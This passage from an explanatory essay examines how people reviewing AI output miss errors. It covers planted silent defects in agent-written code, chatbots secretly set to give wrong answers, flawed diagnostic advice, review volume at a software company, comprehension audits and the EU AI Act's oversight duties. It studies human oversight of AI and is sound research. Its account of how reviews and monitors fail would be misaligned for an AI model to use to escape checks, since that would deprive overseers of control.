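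A reviewer's score is dependable only if it covers many errors, but errors must be rare for the system to seem reliable. If one case in 20 contains an error, each person must review about 400 cases to meet 20 errors, which would take weeks of ordinary work rather than one laboratory session. With dependable scores, the study would need about 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. It would need more than 300 if each person met only one error and about a third of them caught it, as with the missed target in the search-feed experiment.

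The study should also include the CPRS and measures of trust, conscientiousness and skill at the job, because a complacency score is no use to an employer who could get the same information from a work sample. The researchers would have to choose the cut-off in one group of reviewers and test it in another, as the scale's developers did with its two factors.

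## Reviewing AI output: experiments of 2025 and 2026

People can seldom check AI output at a glance, the way they can check an engine gauge. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces a finished report, diagnosis or computer program. A wrong one usually reads as smoothly as a right one, and often no alert flags the error. To be sure, a reviewer may have to redo much of the work, a problem that Lyell and Coiera called verification complexity.

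Reviewing has an advantage over monitoring because finished output remains available. Someone watching gauges can miss a failure by looking away at the wrong moment, but a reviewer can open a document at any time and usually has to accept or reject it. Failing to look at all is a smaller risk than checking the rest of the document but not the part that is wrong.

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, blur this distinction, since people can either watch the steps or wait for the result. The 17 software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated fairly small tasks, so they could skip live monitoring and review the result afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output does not reliably catch agents' mistakes and that people need to assess what an agent does while it works.

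When checking is laborious, people may also stop using the machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments did so because they found the AI's recommendations too demanding to deal with. A count of accepted errors would make these radiologists look like excellent reviewers, even though they had stopped reviewing the AI's output.

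### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted output without examining it carefully. People said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had done well before. One student knew they were not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that during busy periods they could skip checks without noticing. Some did other things while an agent worked, such as watching YouTube. These are recollections from a dozen people, so they suggest reasons for skipping checks but not how often each one applies.

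The main experiment had 36 participants with at least a basic knowledge of the programming language Python. In each task, an AI agent wrote a function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand the code in, it had to pass automatic checks. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

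Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a blatant defect for the third. Code with a silent defect broke one of the less obvious requirements but passed the checks. Code with a blatant defect failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people don't learn to supervise a reliable machine simply by using it.

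Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. They failed to fix the silent defect in 43 tasks for which they rated their confidence, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. A better display may not correct this overconfidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find a computer-using agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

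Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness matched whether they had fixed the defect more closely than their ratings of confidence did. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they had fixed the defect and 3.49 when they had not. But they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), and were not typing for a larger share of that time. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading and thinking during these pauses. That seems likely, but some of the extra time may have come after they found the defect, when they had to correct the code, perhaps wait for the agent, and test again.

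Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Across all the silent-defect tasks, those who fixed the defect made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), about 147 a minute compared with 167 for those who missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure. The gaze measures described general eye movement and did not show whether a participant read the faulty line.

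### Busy reviewers who never test the right thing

The most useful part of the experiment is its record of how far each attempt at checking got. The researchers coded what participants asked the agent and which inputs they tried, and combined this with logs of all the participants' other actions. The table sorts the 71 silent defects by outcome.

| What the participant did | Number of defects |
|---|---|
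| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, for example, an agent had to write a function that added up a customer's charges, some of which were approved, refunded or cancelled. Its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing a cancelled charge might not expose the error. Entering one approved charge and an equal refund would expose it immediately, because the total should be zero.

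Only 6 of the 43 failures came from participants who did nothing beyond the compulsory checks. In most of the others, participants ran code and questioned the agent, and a manager who counted those actions in an activity log would have been satisfied. Some participants only asked the agent to check its own work, which can turn up errors but isn't independent verification. The five who produced the evidence and misread it resemble the students in the life-support simulator who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

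The study is stronger evidence that reviews fail than that complacency is the cause. Two-thirds of the pieces of code were defective at first, so participants never had the long run of good results that normally precedes complacency. No group wrote the functions without an agent, so the study can't establish how many of the same mistakes people would have made by themselves. Beginners may also miss defects for lack of skill, even when they look carefully. The tasks were exercises, and one participant said that they felt unimportant and that higher stakes would have led to more checking.

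After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% in both rounds), but they recognised the defect more often (54% of cases, up from 31%), presumably because they now expected a trap.

A blatant defect may have had a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If a single success undoes the effect of a failure, the positive loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model works much faster than the life-support experiments suggested. However, the 11 cases came from six people. The two counts also add up to 13 of 35, but the paper's overall figure of 40% for silent defects after a blatant one implies 14 of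 the 35.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

Programming takes skill that some of those participants lacked. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short puzzles that most adults can follow, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking an answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

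Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, ran three experiments with seven such puzzles. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

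The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind anyway. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Correct answers raised accuracy by 25 points, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have left people slightly better off on average, at about 51% correct. People who used the chatbot were also more confident than they should have been. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident.

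Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny and stop deliberating. They consider it broader than automation bias, which in their view covers only specific errors. But they recorded whether people opened the chat and what they answered, which doesn't show how much anyone thought. Someone who worked through the puzzle and found the chatbot's explanation convincing looks the same in the data as someone who copied the number. The experiments directly demonstrate commission errors, from which Shaw and Nave infer surrender, much as researchers in 1993 inferred complacency from missed failures.

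In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% with no time limit to 33% with one. On puzzles with the chatbot, it fell by about as much, from 52% to 39%. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so part of the drop may come from people who ran out of time.

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often under the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). The paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that correct AI answers reduced the effect of time pressure. In its pooled analysis, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with correct AI answers. Frequent users lost only about 9 points with correct answers, but they had chosen to use the chatbot often and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

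In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Without AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped most on the puzzle without AI, so a good part of the benefit must have come from people trying harder at puzzles generally. The gap between the last two columns narrowed only from 38 points to 36. But among people who consulted the chatbot, those given payment and feedback rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were evidently better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants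 received either both payment and feedback or neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wanting to be right from that of finding out that the chatbot makes mistakes.

### Doctors with a misleading adviser

People might take more care over a diagnosis than over a puzzle. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol for a randomized trial on this question in *Trust or Verify?* and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

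Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so these averages understate the harm on those cases. If the other three cases were unaffected, these doctors chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

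Doctors could choose whether to use the chatbot, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with a flawed adviser do worse than doctors with none. It shows only that wrong advice is worse than right advice, which would be true of any adviser people sometimes believe. It also cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

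In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model's help. The model cited sources for its answers, and the physicians rated whether each source supported the answer. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice when they found no supporting source, but only 35% when they found at least one. Supporting sources also made them more likely to adopt correct advice, which they did 77% of the time with such a source and 34% without one.

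Citations, like the programmers' passing tests, seem to give the reviewer something to check, and the check succeeds even though the answer is wrong. A source that the model picked is also poor independent evidence. But the ratings may partly reflect belief, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it.

Experts don't always defer to AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a specialised AI model, which was not a language model. The model's predictions were wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 observations a pathologist did worse by adopting its error. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all observations, but it is 10% of those in which the AI was wrong, which is still low. Pathologists have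 to examine the tissue anyway, so checking the AI may have taken little extra effort.

### Twice as much code for each reviewer

Experiments last an hour or two, but people who review AI output at work face a growing amount of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

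The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of all pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

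People reviewed 89% of pull requests at the start and 68% at the end. The share on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Automated AI reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

These percentages make the reviewers look more negligent than they were. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment rose by a factor of about 1.7. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average per reviewer stayed roughly the same. He and colleagues likewise found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers did about as much visible reviewing as before, while the number of pull requests without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

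Moray and Inagaki would say that such reviewers are short of time rather than complacent. Part of the decline also resulted from the company's decision to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found no problems to raise.

Reviewers treated AI-written code no more casually than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in 224 organisations that develop AI. AI-assisted pull requests were reviewed less often than others, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once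 the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-assisted and other pull requests.

Code changes in open-source projects often have no visible review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else. Maintainers may read code without leaving a trace, so these figures are upper limits on how much went unread.

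### Why steady revert rates don't settle the matter

The share of pull requests that developers at the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. These figures do not show the increase in bad code getting through that one might expect if review had become worse.

The merge rate is not very informative, because it largely depends on the reviewers' own decisions. Reverts come later and are more informative, but someone must first notice a defect, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. Developers can also fix faulty code with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no records showing whether the fixes dealt with old or new defects. They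 found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, but they call this evidence coarse. Code that works but is hard to maintain would not show up in any of these figures.

The growth in volume also lowers the revert rate, because reverts undo changes made earlier, when there were fewer changes, but are divided by the current, much larger total. Reverts per developer did rise, by a factor of 1.4.

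The number of escaped defects depends on how good the code was to begin with as well as on review, so even a perfect count would not measure review by itself. In an invented example, 10% of changes are defective and review catches 40% of those, so six in every 100 changes go out with a defect. If better AI tools reduce the defective share to 7.5% but review gets worse and catches only 20%, the number is still six. The automated reviewers make changes in human review even harder to detect, since they may catch what people no longer look for. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right.

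### Time pressure and volume are not a second task

None of these studies varied how many tasks a reviewer had to do at once. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants one programming task at a time, and Shaw and Nave gave theirs one puzzle at a time. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, both groups had the same six cases and the same 75 minutes. The study of 46 physicians and the pathology trial compared work with and without AI. He and colleagues observed a rising volume of work but did not record what else reviewers were doing while they read a change. No other experiment on reviewing AI output appears to have varied the number of concurrent tasks.

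A person solving a puzzle under a 30-second limit has less time but can still give the puzzle their full attention. A long queue of pull requests also differs from multitasking, because a reviewer can finish one before opening the next, and the others don't get worse while they wait, as the manual tasks in the 1993 experiment did. Deadlines and queues may reduce checking for other reasons, but that wouldn't confirm that the three-task result applies to reviewers.

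Some developers now run several coding agents in parallel, and an agent waiting for an answer competes for their attention. The study closest to testing whether this makes them check each agent's work less is *ParallelPilot* (2026), which compared two set-ups for supervising several coding agents. In a questionnaire, participants reported how many agents they felt they could comfortably supervise, with options from one to eight or more. Feeling comfortable is a weak guide to how well people check code, given how confident people were about code with silent defects. A direct test would give the same reviewers code with comparable planted defects while they supervised one agent and then several, with equal time for each piece of code.

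## What makes reviewers check more

No questionnaire can yet identify the people who will check a machine carefully, so an employer who wants better reviews has to change how people work. The easiest change is to tell reviewers to check the machine's work.

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) tested several such instructions and whether two people do better than one. Skitka's report to NASA apparently describes the same experiment in more detail. The 144 students flew simulated flights like those of the 1999 experiment, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The computer aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

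The experimenters told a third of the students that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and another third that they had to. They told the last third to verify every instruction, warned them that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid these errors. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen each time the aid gave an instruction.

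Students given the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the machine's six wrong instructions. Those ordered to verify followed 3.31, and those who had learned about the bias followed 2.59. The "Verify" prompt and the presence of a second person had no effect on how many wrong instructions students followed. No intervention detectably changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

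The benefit of learning about the bias is less certain than it appears in the report, which gives an F ratio of 12.80 for the effect of the instructions. F compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, and here a value above about 3 would be statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply a value nearer 4. With that value, students who knew about the bias still did better than those given ordinary instructions, but their advantage over students who were simply told to verify could be due to chance.

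It makes sense that a warning would help people catch wrong instructions but not missed events. A wrong instruction appears on the screen, so a warned person has something to doubt. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, and the person has to remember to search without a cue. The same probably applies to written AI output. A warned reviewer may question a claim in a summary and still not notice what the summary leaves out.

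It is easier to explain why the second person didn't help. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to watch the screen. The experiment therefore tested a busy helper who shared responsibility, not a colleague who reviewed the work separately. Mosier (2001), *Aircrews and automation bias*, studied the question in aircrews, and according to Skitka the bias persisted there too. But the pilots in what is evidently that study all flew in pairs, so it can't show whether a pilot flying alone would have made more errors.

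Giving reviewers an instruction takes a few minutes. Adding a second reviewer may double the cost of the review, and these results give no reason to pay for one who sits beside the first and looks at the same screen.

### Having to answer for the result

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave 181 people a similar task and made some of them accountable for how they did it. Those accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias, but accountability for speed did not help. People apparently put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. Employers who hold people accountable for volume, like the company that wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer, may therefore get less checking.

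Accountability may affect professionals less than students. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of their glass-cockpit pilots accountable, but this made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who felt more accountable did check more, however. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little.

Warning people that a system can make errors may lead them to check it more than telling them they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to choose job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some got only general information. Those who read about errors checked more, but those who read about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more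 also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this is only a correlation.

The two results on responsibility are compatible if reviewers check more because they expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. Accountability would then take more work than adding a sentence to a manual, because a manager would have to look at some of the decisions and ask about them. Payment and feedback improved accuracy on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but feedback also requires someone who knows the right answer.

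### Practice with attention, and turns without the machine

If people miss failures because other tasks draw their attention away, training might help them divide it better. In variable-priority training, an instructor changes which task matters most from one practice session to the next, so that learners find out how much attention each task needs. Metzger, Duley and colleagues applied this to complacency in 2000, recording eye movements as well as performance. The method suits tasks that run at the same time and go wrong at different speeds when neglected. A reviewer reading one document at a time has a different problem, and no study appears to have tried the training on people who review AI output, so there is little reason yet to spend working hours on it.

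There is a better case for handing the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the three-task simulation over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines by hand for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. For everyone else, the automation ran throughout.

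Everyone detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken back the task detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running again. The experiment did not isolate the reason. Working by hand may have reminded people how to read the gauges or broken the monotony. Malfunctions that needed a response were also more common during the manual period, which may have made people more alert to them.

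For someone who reviews AI output, the equivalent is to do an occasional case without the AI. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and 20 minutes to review when an AI has drafted it. Writing one report in ten by hand raises the average to 24 minutes, so the reviewer still saves 36 of the 40 minutes. Giving up four minutes per report is reasonable if the benefit carries over, but the experiment followed people for less than an hour after the manual period, and a reviewer would need to know whether the benefit lasts a day or a week.

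### Displaying the machine's confidence

A reviewer who can't check everything needs to know where errors are likely. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also had a display of the aid's confidence at each moment. The pilots with this display had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

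This works only if the machine's confidence is justified. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles. The confidence was well calibrated for eight puzzles (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), the reverse for seven, and medium for five.

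Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after well-calibrated advice and by 2 points after miscalibrated advice. The figures from Fregosi and colleagues support the explanation that people followed the confidence label. This is simpler than the researchers' suggestion that participants may have sensed when the confidence was misplaced. Automation bias, measured by how readily people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, was 0.46 when the AI's advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. These are also the figures for miscalibrated and calibrated advice, respectively, because wrong advice is by definition miscalibrated when its confidence is high and calibrated when its confidence is low. People also rejected right advice much more often when it came with low confidence.

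The experiment had no condition without confidence labels, so it can't establish whether labels are better than no labels. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. Even so, while a confidence display adds no time and may save a good deal, a reviewer who uses it to decide what to skip will miss the errors about which the system is most confident.

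### Planting errors in real work

People who have seen an aid fail during training check it more thoroughly afterwards. An employer can do the same in ordinary work by putting known errors into the review queue. Reviewers then see errors more often, can find out which ones they missed, and never know which case is a test.

Airport security services already plant false threats for screeners to find. Threat image projection software adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags, and afterwards shows the screener a message that the threat was artificial. Its routine use is good evidence that planting errors is practical, but weaker evidence that it helps screeners catch more real threats, because real bombs are too rare for anyone to measure a change.

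In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. Short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare again and there was no feedback. But people improved because they became more willing to report a target, though they were no better at telling targets from harmless objects. A reviewer who changes in the same way will also reject more correct output.

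In the most relevant evidence from AI review, programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to catch more silent defects right after a blatant one. The evidence is thin, but the effect appeared to fade quickly. If it does, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert.

Planted errors also let an employer estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses. Suppose a colleague plants 10 errors in a batch of documents, and the reviewer finds 6 of them along with 9 real errors. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the 9 are about 60% of the real errors, so the batch contained about 15 real errors and about 6 remain. But with only 10 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could be from about 31% to 83%, which puts the number remaining between about 2 and 20.

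The larger problem is the assumption that errors are equally hard to find. The programmers' results showed that some defects are much easier to find than others, so whoever writes the planted errors largely determines the score. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors and search only for those. Someone has to write convincing errors, record them and remove every one before the work is released. A forgotten error in a prescription or a contract could do more harm than the review prevents.

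### Explaining the work to an auditor

Planted errors test whether a reviewer finds a mistake. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes testing whether people understand what they have approved. It is meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems and now have AI write much of their code.

An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without notifying the people responsible. Those people would then have to explain the design, the results and the reasons for their decisions at a meeting called at short notice. They could use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them would have to give an adequate answer. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends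 on the work until the team had closed the gap. Individuals would face no penalty, partly so that they have less reason to cheat.

If auditors choose work at random, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* audits is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

where *p* is the share of work that would fail. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would, it takes 45 audits to reach even 90%. The audits are therefore good at exposing a general loss of understanding and poor at finding an isolated lapse.

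Nobody has tested comprehension audits. The proposal says there is no practical experience with them and the grading criteria are immature, and it calls for a trial at a leading AI company. Its code review data show a decline in comments, which may be a reason to want audits but can't establish that they work.

The proposal also suggests that people will check more if they know they may be audited, and cites experiments by Mosier and colleagues as evidence. The 1998 experiment with pilots gives little support for this, though the results with students are more encouraging. The audits would take a lot of skilled people's time, since auditors need the same expertise as the people they question, and each meeting could occupy several people for up to 90 minutes. Someone can also understand a piece of work thoroughly and still miss a wrong sign in it.

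### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

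These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force that July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

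Awareness seems to help somewhat, on the evidence so far. Students who knew about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, and participants in the hiring experiment checked more after reading that the system could make errors. But the students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, minutes after hearing that people tend to do so, and they missed as many unannounced events as anyone else. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did worse with flawed advice despite their training in evaluating AI output. A provider who met the duty with a warning in the manual would probably change little. Reviewers also need enough time, independent sources and the authority to reject an answer, and the article's other requirements only partly cover these.

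Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The crew experiments are not direct evidence against this rule, because they tested two people who watched one screen together. Two separate checks would help if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes, but they are more likely to do so when both have seen the machine's answer first.

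### A routine for checking legal citations

Between calls and other work, a lawyer might have to check 20 citations in a court brief drafted by an AI system. A case may not exist, may not support the point, may be misquoted, or may have been overruled. The AI may also have left out a case that goes against her client. Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to her software, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law but not ordinary legal drafting.

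In the table, "tested" means an experiment has tried the step, though on different tasks and with people who weren't lawyers. "Inferred" means the step follows from evidence about why people miss errors.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the draft, list the cases she would expect to find in it | Untested | Warnings did not reduce omission errors, so she needs something to compare the draft with |
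| Set aside time for the citations and take no calls during it | Inferred | People supervising a machine missed more failures when they had other tasks |
| Look up every case in a legal database, without using the AI's links or summaries | Inferred | Prescribers who spent less time on independent references made more errors |
| Write down what the court decided before rereading the draft's account of it | Untested | Some students opened the right readings and did not take them in |
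| Ask of each case whether the quotation is exact and whether a later court overruled it | Inferred | Programmers who missed defects had mostly run only general checks |
| Ignore the AI's stated confidence when deciding whether to check a case | Inferred | People followed confident advice even when it was wrong |
| Research one legal point in ten without the AI | Tested | Ten minutes of manual monitoring improved later detection in a flight simulation |
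| Now and then, check a copy in which a colleague has altered two citations | Untested | Bursts of frequent targets helped in laboratory searches, but nobody appears to have tried this in legal review |
| Explain two citations, chosen at random, to a senior colleague | Partly tested | Accountability for accuracy helped students, but imposed accountability did not help pilots |

Suppose it takes two minutes to look up a case and confirm that it is still good law, and six more to read the relevant passage and compare it with the draft. Checking all 20 citations this way takes 160 minutes. If the lawyer has only an hour, she can look up all 20 cases in 40 minutes, then spend 18 minutes reading the relevant passages of the three cases that matter most to the argument and comparing them with the draft. She would know that the other 17 cases exist and are still good law, but not whether they support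 the brief, and she should tell her senior colleague this before anyone signs it.
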